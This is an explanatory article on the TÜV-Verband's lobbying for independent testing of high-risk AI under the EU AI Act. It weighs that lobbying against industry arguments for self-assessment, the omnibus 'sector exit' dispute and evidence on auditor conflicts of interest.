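# Criticism of the TÜV-Verband's AI lobbying: commercial interest, independent testing and self-assessment

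## What does the TÜV-Verband want, and who tests AI systems under EU law?

The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies in politics, wants EU law to require an independent test of every high-risk AI system before it goes on sale. Manufacturers and software firms mostly prefer to assess their own systems, which the law already allows in most cases. Both sides have money at stake, since TÜV companies sell such tests and manufacturers would have to pay for them.

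The law at issue is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since August 2024. Its main safety and documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, hiring, credit scoring and border control. Others are AI components of products, such as medical devices and lifts, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. All high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. The dispute is over whether the provider carries out this assessment alone (self-assessment, which the Act calls "internal control") or a body independent of the provider does it (third-party assessment).

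### The companies, the association and the laboratory

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. Steam boiler owners founded the first ones in the nineteenth century to prevent boiler explosions. Today's TÜV companies, such as TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD, are private testing and certification firms. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) count the TÜV groups among the largest firms in the field, with thousands of staff and work in many industries.

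The TÜV companies' income comes largely from fees. A motorist pays for the periodic roadworthiness test, a building owner for the inspection of a lift, and a manufacturer for the certification of a product. Where a statute makes the test compulsory, the customer can often choose the tester but cannot decline the test, so the scope of compulsory testing directly affects the size of the companies' market. EU product law follows this pattern, as the manufacturer picks and pays a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. The AI omnibus, the package of amendments that became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the payment rule even for certain systems supervised by the Commission's own AI Office. For those systems, the Commission hands the test to a notified body, and the provider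 pays that body directly.

The TÜV-Verband's evidence to the German parliament, *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), describes the association's task as representing the political interests of the TÜV testing organisations and promoting exchange among its members. Its entry in the Bundestag's public lobbying register, *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), gives the aim of its lobbying as a high level of protection and a working single market, resting on the contribution of independent tests and notified bodies.

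The TÜV AI.Lab has ties to both the association and the TÜV companies. In 2022 the association still presented it as its own project, meant to work out what testing AI requires and to support the development of test standards. In 2023 five TÜV companies set it up as a joint venture that develops criteria and methods for testing AI. The lab is not a neutral research institute in the political debate, since it also publishes demands with the association, as in their joint white paper on the most capable AI models, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*. The companies still sell the testing services and now have a first joint AI certification programme, which the TÜV-Verband announced in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*.

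### From legal requirement to CE marking

Conformity assessment starts with the requirements in the law. For high-risk AI systems, these cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirements are worded broadly. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

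Standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them, which in practice means the private bodies CEN and CENELEC. A standard counts as harmonised once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a product which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. These standards can be very specific. For toys, one deals with trampolines and another with chemistry sets. Providers may ignore a harmonised standard and interpret the law for themselves. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that many would, because following the standard is cheaper and legally safer, and they concluded that the real rule-making would probably happen in the standards bodies.

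The next step is the assessment, much of which is document review, whether the provider or a notified body does it. Under self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and plan for monitoring the product after sale. Under third-party assessment, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, can demand further tests or run its own, and issues a certificate if satisfied.

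The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product even if a notified body has checked everything. Finally, the provider affixes the CE marking, which allows the product to be sold throughout the EU. Public market surveillance authorities can still investigate the product and order it off the market. Germany plans to concentrate this supervision of AI in the Bundesnetzagentur, its federal network regulator. The TÜV-Verband welcomed this choice in *KI-MIG*, a press release on the German implementing law.

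### Who assesses which system

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses an AI system. The version in force since 27 July 2026 is easiest to follow in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a mark-up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

For most stand-alone uses, Article 43 has providers assess their own AI systems, without a notified body. This applies to points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants writes and checks its own documentation, signs the declaration and puts the product on the market. The 2026 amendments did not change this rule.

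The rules differ for biometrics (point 1 of Annex III), which covers remote identification of people, sorting people into categories by bodily features, and emotion recognition. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The amendments didn't change these rules either.

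AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure of the product's own law. Where the medical-device rules already require a notified body to assess diagnostic software, that body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. The European Union amended this part of the Act in 2026, so a product that falls under both annexes now follows the product law. Machinery is no longer in this group. The AI Act's requirements will instead apply to it through the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must supplement with AI rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

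The high-risk requirements will apply to the stand-alone uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028.

### What happens when there is no standard

A firm that sells emotion-recognition software to market researchers can assess itself if it follows a harmonised standard that covers the legal requirements. If CEN and CENELEC have not finished that standard, the firm has to hire a notified body to assess the same product. When standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", and a firm that follows them can also assess itself.

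Some product laws similarly let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under Article 43, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The 2026 text adds that nobody has to choose a third-party assessment just because a product has a high-risk AI component. The two rules are in the same subparagraph and do not fit together perfectly. The most natural reading is that a manufacturer may still do without a notified body if AI standards exist and it applies them.

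If there is no standard, the provider of the hiring software still assesses its own product, with only the text of the law to guide it. For emotion recognition, an outside tester does the assessment in that case.

The legislators cited late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment structures. The extra time helps providers who hope to assess themselves, because each standard completed before the deadline removes a reason to use a notified body.

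### Notified bodies in the draft and in the final law

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it odd that the Commission's April 2021 draft described at length how to set up notified bodies for AI but gave them almost nothing to do. Among stand-alone uses, only biometrics required a notified body, at first only for remote identification, and only until harmonised standards were available. Because the Commission expected the standards before the law took effect, the two scholars thought that notified bodies specific to the AI Act might never be needed. The exception was AI in products such as medical devices, where notified bodies under the product laws would continue to work as before.

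The final law differs somewhat from this. The biometric group now contains three kinds of system. The standards were late, but they may still be ready before the duties begin, because the duties have been postponed. The larger change is that, under the 2026 text, notified bodies that already work under the product laws may assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Notified bodies with an AI Act designation will therefore very probably exist, and most of their compulsory work will come from products that needed a notified body anyway. The 2021 observation still holds for stand-alone uses outside biometrics.

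### What the association asked for

In written evidence for a public hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 26 September 2022, the TÜV-Verband called a provider's own declaration insufficient for high-risk AI. It asked that a notified body check every such system before sale, including those in public services. It also proposed removing the self-assessment option for biometric systems.

It gave four reasons. A notified body takes no part in making or using the system, so it has no conflict of interest, and the state supervises its independence. Notified bodies also have trained staff and equipment, which manufacturers often lack, in the experience of the association's members. EU law already requires outside tests for riskier products such as medical devices and lifts. Finally, independent tests promote innovation because they turn "AI made in Europe" into a promise of quality.

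The argument from existing law is the easiest to check, and it is partly right. EU product law requires notified bodies to assess many dangerous products. But its general framework, a 2008 decision quoted by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, presumes that the manufacturer knows the design and production best and is therefore "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure". The statement bases its claim about manufacturers' competence on the members' own experience, without figures, and offers no evidence on innovation.

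In July 2023, as Parliament, Council and Commission began to negotiate the final text, the TÜV-Verband followed up with detailed proposals in its *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023). It repeated its call for compulsory certification of every high-risk system and added that notified bodies generally need comprehensive access to the necessary data, such as source code and training or validation data. It argued that existing confidentiality duties protect trade secrets well enough, and suggested public funding to lower the costs for small firms. The association also wanted external tests for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, if legislators judged them highly critical. It conceded that comprehensive test tools did not yet exist, but argued that this hampers a provider's internal assessment just as much.

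| Demand | Law in force |
|---|---|
| A notified body for every high-risk system (2022, 2023) | Rejected. Self-assessment remains the rule for stand-alone uses outside biometrics. |
| A review of the product laws, so that more AI products, such as toys, can count as high-risk (2022, 2023) | Not adopted. The 2026 amendments instead narrowed the definition of a safety component. |
| No opt-out from the high-risk class (2023) | Rejected. A provider can document that a listed system poses no significant risk, and register it. |
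| Comprehensive access to data and source code (2023) | Partly met. Notified bodies get the data sets as far as their task requires, and the trained model only as a last resort. The access rules do not mention source code. |
| A new assessment after a substantial modification (2022) | Adopted. |
| Certificates limited to four years (2023) | Adopted for stand-alone uses; five years for AI in products. |
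| One quality management system per product (2023) | Adopted in substance. Providers can build the AI duties into an existing system. |
| Outside tests for highly critical foundation models (2023) | Rejected. Article 43 contains no route for models. |
| No double designation of existing notified bodies (lobby register) | Partly met. Bodies must apply under the AI Act, but once for all product laws, and in a combined procedure where the product law offers one. |

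The TÜV-Verband did well on the rules for how notified bodies work but badly on who has to hire one. Its successes are weak evidence of its influence, because the European Parliament proposed the four-year limit and the use of existing quality management systems, and the association only supported them. In September 2026 it again called for independent tests of powerful AI models before release.

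The TÜV-Verband's main demand could still succeed without a new law. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to the stand-alone uses in points 2 to 8, in whole or in part, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

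## Does the association's commercial interest undermine its case?

If the Commission used its power to extend third-party assessment to hiring, credit or education software, TÜV companies would be among the firms selling the extra tests. An obvious criticism is that the TÜV-Verband presents its members' commercial interest as safety policy. A short search found no industry association, politician, journalist or lobbying watchdog that names the TÜV-Verband in making this criticism about AI. However, there is plenty of material that could support it, mostly from the association and the TÜV companies themselves.

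### The lobby register

The title of the association's entry on the AI omnibus, Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), ends with "im Sinne der Prüfstellen", roughly "in the interest of the testing bodies". In the description, the association says it follows the negotiations from the viewpoint of independent testers and wants legal certainty, workable designation procedures and a quick build-up of testing and supervisory structures. It adds that simplification must not lower the level of protection for consumers, safety and fundamental rights. In its entry on the German implementing law, Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2026), it again seeks both a high level of protection and planning certainty for notified bodies.

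The association's register entry states that it lobbies "exclusively in its own interest". This is evidently standard wording for organisations that do their own lobbying, since TÜV Rheinland's entry contains the identical sentence, but it is easy to misread as an admission. The association's description of its tasks, which is more informative, lists representing its members' common positions and, directly after that, selflessly serving the common good in technology.

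For 2025, the TÜV-Verband declared lobbying costs of 1,120,001 to 1,130,000 euros and 6.33 full-time positions, according to Lobbyregister's *TÜV-Verband e.V* (2026). These figures cover 64 legislative projects, from medical devices to the inspection of driverless cars, so the share spent on AI is unknown. Among the companies, TÜV Rheinland declared 300,001 to 310,000 euros in Lobbyregister's *TÜV Rheinland AG* (2026), and TÜV SÜD declared 390,001 to 400,000 euros in Lobbyregister's *TÜV SÜD AG* (2026). Adding the three sums might count some money twice, because members' dues are the association's main source of income.

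The association and the companies also share leaders. Dirk Stenkamp, the association's president, is chief executive of TÜV NORD, as the TÜV-Verband noted when its members elected him. TÜV Rheinland names a single lobbyist, its chief executive Michael Fübi, who is also a deputy chairman of the association. The company says that he lobbies mostly in the name of associations and concedes that his roles are not always clearly separate. TÜV Rheinland's entry on the AI Act uses the same wording as the association's.

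TÜV Rheinland is most open about markets in an entry on the EU rules for sustainability reports, where it asks lawmakers to open up the audit market by admitting testers besides accountants. This is one company's aim on a subject other than AI, but it shows that a TÜV company can treat who may test as a question of market access.

### What TÜV companies already sell

TÜV companies already earn money from the AI Act without a broader testing requirement. In November 2025, TÜV SÜD announced voluntary conformity certificates for AI products, training, and "gap assessments", which compare a product with the legal requirements. The certificate does not replace the provider's declaration of conformity or entitle anyone to use the CE marking. A few months earlier, TÜV SÜD (2025) introduced a test mark for AI outside the Act's strict requirements, such as software that controls automatic sliding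 doors to save energy.

Other TÜV companies offer similar services. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) describes a seal that draws on the AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Nachfrage nach KI-Weiterbildung steigt* (2025), the company offers about 50 AI courses, and the AI Act's legal requirements are among the topics most in demand. Stenkamp said in heise online's *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs* that TÜV NORD wants to be a pioneer in testing large language models.

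TÜV SÜD said in its November announcement that AI in the higher risk classes must have its conformity verified by a notified body. This is true of many medical devices but not of most stand-alone uses. The mistake happens to favour the seller, since a maker of hiring software who relied on the announcement could pay for a test that the law does not require. The association did not make this mistake in its 2023 paper, which described the draft rule correctly.

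### An interested advocate can still be right

The TÜV companies would gain from compulsory tests, which is a reason to check the association's argument but does not refute it. Whether self-assessment misses dangerous faults depends on how providers behave, regardless of whether the TÜV companies profit from testing. The manufacturers on the other side of the debate also have a financial interest.

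The association's commercial interest affects how much weight some of its evidence deserves. Outsiders cannot check claims that rest on its members' own experience, as they can with claims about what EU product law requires. A lobby group also chooses what to leave out. The papers from 2022 and 2023 contain no estimate of how many faults notified bodies find that providers miss, which would be the most important figure.

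For a survey commissioned by the TÜV-Verband in 2026, the polling institute forsa asked 1,009 people whom they trusted most to check the safety of AI. Of these, 55% chose testing organisations and 6% chose the makers. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, as the margin of error for a sample of this size is about three percentage points. But the survey measures reputation, and most Germans know the TÜV name from car inspections. The result gives some support to the association's claim that independent tests would create trust, though it does not show whether those tests would find more faults.

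### When the client chooses the tester

A different objection is that the test results could be biased, even if the association is right about self-assessment. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, so a tester that fails too many products may lose clients to a more lenient competitor.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat required many plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired its own private auditor. For two years, the researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, while the rest kept the old system. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool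 and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the reported values lay just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was probably not just a few dishonest people.

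The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the payment rule from that of the repeat measurements. The setting also differs from European certification. Gujarat's audits were cheap, and a large testing group has more to lose from a scandal than a small local auditor. Pollution readings are easy to repeat, whereas much of an AI assessment consists of judging documents. This could make the problem worse for AI, because a lenient judgement is harder to detect than a false number. The 80% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for notified bodies, but the trial shows that the way auditors are hired can corrupt an outside test.

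### The breast implants and the dam

Critics of testing firms can also point to two disasters. In one, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before the French authorities stopped their sale in 2010. TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and had assessed its quality management system and design documents. TÜV Rheinland has argued that PIP deceived it too and that its task did not include testing the implants themselves.

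The courts have only partly accepted this defence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed one patient's claim, but in 2020 it held that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body that breached its duties. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

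The PIP case is awkward for both sides of the AI debate. An outside assessor who mainly read documents missed a fraud that lasted for years, and assessment under the AI Act also relies heavily on documents. But self-assessment would have left the check to the company committing the fraud. The EU reacted by tightening third-party assessment, and its 2017 medical device regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

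The other disaster fits the objection about payment more closely. In January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable in 2018 for the mine's owner, Vale. Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale had replaced another engineering firm that refused to sign such a declaration. In January 2020 they charged sixteen people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and both companies with environmental crimes. TÜV SÜD says the declaration complied with the law and the technical standards, and denies legal responsibility. Relatives of victims have brought civil claims against the company in Munich.

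The subsidiary was not acting as an EU notified body, and Brazilian mining law governed its work. But the owner chose and paid the inspector, as a manufacturer does in Europe. Two notorious failures cannot show how often testers fail, because nobody hears about the dangerous products they stop.

### How far the replies go

Defenders of third-party assessment can point to legal safeguards. A notified body has to prove its competence to the state, usually through accreditation by a public body. Article 31 of the AI Act requires it to be independent of the provider and bars it from consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It must normally carry liability insurance. The EU's 2008 framework for product law also prohibits tying assessors' pay to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results.

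These safeguards address the objection about biased tests with varying success. Accreditation can keep out incompetent testers, but Gujarat also licensed its auditors, and they still gave their clients false results. The pay rule protects individual assessors from temptation, but their company still needs the client's next order. Liability gives the company a reason to be strict if injured people can win in court. The PIP patients' lawsuits took many years and had different outcomes in different countries. Winning could be even harder in AI cases, because a rejected job applicant may never find out that faulty software was the reason.

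The ban on consultancy matters for the services described above. In the lobby register, the association counts consulting, testing and certification among its members' independent and neutral services. A TÜV company that tells a provider how to fix its documentation should not later certify it as a notified body. A gap assessment that only lists shortcomings is probably harmless. But listing shortcomings is hard to separate from advising on how to fix them, and the authorities that designate and supervise notified bodies will have to enforce the distinction.

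The association has asked for stricter supervision of testers. In its July 2023 paper, the TÜV-Verband called for uniform designation rules across the EU and supported qualification standards for the officials who assess notified bodies. Such rules would make it harder for a manufacturer to seek out a lenient body in another member state. They would also protect established testers from cheaper competitors, so here the public interest and the members' interest coincide.

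The association's main reply, in the same paper, is that only an independent test can rule out the provider's conflict of interest. This is partly right, because an outside tester's conflict is usually smaller, at least where the tester does not depend heavily on any single client. A provider that fails its own product may lose all sales of that product, while a notified body that fails it risks one client's fees. The notified body also risks losing its designation if it is caught passing bad products. But it still has a financial interest in the result, so independent testing usually reduces the conflict of interest without eliminating it.

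In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband went further and demanded compulsory tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, before release. Public authorities could carry out the tests, or independent testing organisations could do so "in öffentlichem Auftrag" (under public commission). If the state selects the tester, the developer cannot choose a lenient one. This is close to one of the changes in Gujarat, although the proposal would work best if the state also controlled the fee and had some results checked again. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six US companies agreed in December 2026 to hire outside auditors. Those companies, by contrast, will remain the auditors' clients.

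The September proposal does less to answer the charge of self-interest, since TÜV companies could win the public contracts. *Frontier-KI*, a later white paper by the association and the TÜV AI.Lab, proposes that testing organisations contribute their expertise on AI in industrial plants, transport and energy, all fields in which TÜV companies already work. Still, the association also asked for more resources for the EU's AI Office and Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute. Both are public bodies that could do some of the testing themselves, so a lobby interested only in its members' sales would have little reason to ask for this.

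Oddly, the association has not made public commissioning a general principle. Its 2022 and 2023 demands for high-risk systems left providers to choose their own testers, as usual. If the state should choose who tests a chatbot model, the same reasoning applies to software that decides on loans.

### Do researchers without a stake agree?

One way to test whether the association's position depends on its commercial interest is to see whether people without that interest hold the same position. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which researches digital society, seems to be an example. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, recommend compulsory third-party audits for all high-risk AI systems and want the German government to press the Commission to use its power under Article 43(6).

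The paper is less independent of the testing industry than it looks. Two of its nine authors, Vasilios Danos and Fabian Langer, work for TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜVIT), a TÜV NORD group company that, according to its own leaflet, sells tests of how well AI models protect personal data. Most of the other authors work at universities or at the institute itself, so the paper still shows that researchers outside the industry find the position reasonable.

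Its evidence is also a stronger argument for outside scrutiny than for commercial testing, because no paid certifier discovered the problem in either case that Berendt and colleagues cite. One is Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud, which disproportionately targeted people on low incomes and which journalists investigated. The other is the screening software of the US company Workday. They present it as certified to have had a discriminatory effect, but the court had only allowed a claim of age discrimination to proceed on behalf of a group and had not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

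This may be why the proposal differs from the association's on who should audit. Berendt and colleagues list academics, journalists, affected communities and accredited testing bodies as possible auditors, as long as no dependency on the audited firm compromises their impartiality. They note that some experts would exclude any auditor with a financial relationship to the firm, while others accept paid auditors if the conflict of interest is managed. The TÜV-Verband wants notified bodies to do the auditing, which would reserve the compulsory work for organisations like its members.

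The researchers also want a central register of audit results, open to authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public. Outsiders could use it to compare testers and notice if one passes every client. The researchers ask for repeated audits or continuous monitoring after a system goes into use, whereas the association, in its 2023 paper, supported certificates that expire after four years. The researchers are not quite consistent about which systems should need third-party audits. Their detailed recommendation covers all high-risk systems, but in their closing list they ask for such audits only where internal assessment is insufficient. Under that narrower version, someone would first have to show where self-assessment falls short.

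## What is the case for letting manufacturers assess their own AI?

Defenders of self-assessment argue that a provider knows its own system best, that EU law has long let makers of other products assess those products themselves, and that there are too few testers for compulsory outside testing, which would also be expensive. They made these arguments in the 2026 negotiations on the AI omnibus and got part of what they wanted.

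### The provider's knowledge

The idea that the manufacturer is best placed to assess a product comes from the EU's 2008 framework for product law, and it carries over to AI fairly well. A provider chose the training data, has seen earlier versions fail and can repeat a test after each update. An outside assessor mostly sees documents, and only for a limited time. But a provider that discovers its hiring software underrates older applicants may not fix the fault, because delaying the launch would cost money.

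The TÜV-Verband replied that many manufacturers lack the staff and equipment for testing. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) gives a better answer. Typical AI problems, such as skewed training data, erratic behaviour after a small change in the input and users' blind trust in the output, can occur in a lift, a toy or a medical device. A lift manufacturer may therefore know lifts well but know little about these problems. But the same could be true of a notified body for lifts, so this is an argument for AI expertise rather than for outside testing in itself.

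### Precedent and liability

Self-assessment is also the normal procedure for many products with a CE marking. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2025) cites self-assessment as an example of how the AI Act limits the burden on providers.

Defenders of self-assessment add that a provider remains accountable because it signs the declaration of conformity, may have to pay damages, and can lose access to the market if the authorities find a breach. How well this works depends on the kind of harm. A worker injured by a robot knows about the injury and whom to sue. The EU's revised product liability rules, which expressly cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. They do not cover people unfairly refused a job or a loan because of faulty software, yet the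 Act relies most on self-assessment for these stand-alone uses.

Market surveillance has a different weakness, because it mostly starts after the sale and needs working authorities. Industry cites the lack of notified bodies as an argument for self-assessment, but the authorities that should catch bad self-assessments are also behind schedule, as the European Union conceded when it postponed the high-risk duties.

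### The legislators' own reason

The AI Act explains its preference for self-assessment in recital 125, part of the law's non-binding introduction. The recital acknowledges that complex and risky AI systems need a suitable assessment procedure involving notified bodies. But it limits this procedure for stand-alone uses, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers' experience is in product safety and these systems pose different risks.

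This reasoning supports the manufacturers for now, but it depends on the testers' inexperience, so the TÜV-Verband can fairly argue that it weakens as notified bodies learn to assess AI. The recital is also of little help to makers of lifts or medical devices, the kind of products at issue in the omnibus dispute, because certifiers already have experience with product safety.

### The omnibus dispute

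Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, such as medical devices and toys. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU must first write AI requirements into the product's own law. Industry associations wanted to move all of Section A into Section B, and the European Parliament adopted this position on 26 March 2026. Opponents called the plan a "sector exit".

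The German electrical and digital industry association, ZVEI, argued in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* that the AI requirements would remain, but in laws that fit the product, and that self-assessment would become possible again. It wrote that without suitable standards, manufacturers have to use outside testers, which raises costs without automatically making products safer. The paper closely follows the 2026 *Q&A* by DIGITALEUROPE, the European association of the digital industry, and lists it as a source, so the two amount to one argument. DIGITALEUROPE was blunter, accusing the certification industry of defending a guaranteed stream of compulsory assessments.

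Article 43 of the AI Act makes the AI requirements part of the assessment under the product law, so both associations exaggerated when they complained that manufacturers faced two separate assessments of the same product. DIGITALEUROPE claims in one answer that the two procedures "cannot be merged into one", but explains Article 43 correctly in a later answer. Its better point is that the requirements overlap or clash even within a single procedure. For example, medical device law allows a risk if the clinical benefit justifies it, whereas the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible.

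The TÜV AI.Lab published its analysis in the same month as Parliament's vote. It searched the 12 product laws in Section A for any mention of AI, autonomous systems or systems that keep changing, and found none in 11 of them. The exception was the Machinery Regulation, which has rules for machines whose behaviour evolves by itself and for autonomous mobile machines. These rules do not cover AI that stops learning before sale, which the lab considers especially common in practice. It concluded that a sector exit would leave a gap of 5 to 10 years at best.

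The two sides' claims can both be true, because the lab counted what product laws contained in March 2026, while ZVEI and DIGITALEUROPE described what those laws would contain after the reform. The count refutes the view, which the lab attributed to Parliament, that product law already dealt with AI, but it does not show that product law cannot do so. Legislators left AI out of the new Toy Regulation on purpose, for example, since its recitals refer to the AI Act on that subject.

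The lab also overstated its result when it wrote that AI in these sectors would not be regulated at all during the gap. It had noted earlier that the medical device rules contain general requirements for software design and risk management.

The length of the gap is a forecast, so the count cannot support it. The lab expected the EU to finish changing the product laws in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest and the new duties to apply from the early to mid-2030s. DIGITALEUROPE objected that the Commission could add the requirements through delegated acts, secondary legislation that is faster to pass than a new law. It also pointed out that the omnibus would delay the high-risk duties for products in any case. By the lab's dates, the gap would last roughly two to seven years from August 2028, when those duties now begin.

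The lab's best argument was that Parliament's text did not oblige anyone to write the missing AI rules. DIGITALEUROPE replied that the text empowered the Commission to write them, but the Commission could still choose not to.

Industry also had some support from outside the trade associations. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief by Hacker, Kilian and Costas for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, draws on interviews with companies about the AI Act. It finds that companies struggle most where the Act overlaps with other EU laws, especially those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, rather than with the Act itself. This is a good reason to align the rules sector by sector. But interviews about where companies feel burdened don't show whether their own assessments are reliable, and lawmakers could align the rules and still require a notified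 body.

### How the omnibus ended

Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Of the product laws in Section A, only the one on machinery moved to Section B.

The final text also met the lab's main objection, because it obliges the Commission to write the AI requirements for machinery and to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The deadline is the day in August 2028 when the high-risk duties begin for other products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. There will be no gap of 5 to 10 years if the Commission meets the deadline. A delay would leave a gap because the Act's high-risk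 requirements no longer apply directly to machines.

The move also does not bring self-assessment to every machine, because the Machinery Regulation itself requires a notified body for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. For fixed models, whether manufacturers can assess their own will depend largely on how the Commission words the new requirements and whether suitable standards exist.

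The other products stay in Section A, but industry won a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as a particular AI Act requirement, so that this requirement can be limited. The lab's count is relevant here too, because the Commission has no basis for relaxing the Act's rules on training data if a product law doesn't cover training data. The requirements on quality and risk management for medical devices are more likely to be limited.

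In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the end of double testing and documentation but thought the deal did not go far enough. According to *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Sektor-Exit’* (2026) on the news site datensicherheit.de, the TÜV-Verband approved of the longer deadlines but expected the machinery exit to cause legal uncertainty and more bureaucracy.

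The debate has since turned to medical devices, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move to Section B as well. The omnibus did not move them, but a separate reform of the medical device regulations still could. TÜV-Verband's September press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against this. On 3 December 2026 Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform, and the TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. TÜV companies have more at stake here than with most AI products, because notified bodies already assess many medical devices.

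### Too few notified bodies

Compulsory testing is only useful if enough bodies are available to carry it out. DIGITALEUROPE cites TEAM-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, as saying that only about 20 of 44 such bodies planned to seek designation under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE also says that when the EU tightened its medical device rules, certification times rose from 9–12 months to 12–24 months and costs rose by 260%. The European Commission conceded in its omnibus proposal that the designation of conformity assessment bodies was running late.

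The TÜV-Verband replies that the state should work faster. In July 2026 it called for efficient procedures for designating notified bodies and for market surveillance to be set up quickly. The simpler application procedure in the omnibus should help. The interim power of existing notified bodies to assess AI will help less because, according to the recitals, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026 and so ends about six months before the product duties begin. It is mainly useful to manufacturers who want an early assessment.

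The shortage is a good argument against introducing outside tests everywhere at once, but a weak one against them in the long run, since firm demand for tests would give testers a reason to expand. It is still a real problem for the TÜV-Verband's 2022 demand that a notified body assess every high-risk system. That would have added hiring, credit and education software to the workload of a testing system that was struggling to prepare for products. The number of bodies is only a rough guide to capacity, because one large body may handle far more work than several small ones.

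### Late standards

Manufacturers of products with high-risk AI can assess their own products only if standards cover all the AI requirements, and DIGITALEUROPE expected the first standards to be incomplete. A single gap in the standards could then force a manufacturer to hire a notified body, even if the product had not changed.

Defenders of the rule can reasonably answer that an outside opinion is most useful when there is no agreed standard. But the notified body doesn't have an agreed standard either, and two bodies could judge the same system differently. The legislators postponed the duties and also told the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together.

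### What would testing cost?

According to ZVEI, the Commission estimates costs of up to 319,000 euros for a single high-risk AI product, or 23,850 to 40,400 euros if the manufacturer can build on existing tools such as a risk management system. ZVEI believes the true costs are higher.

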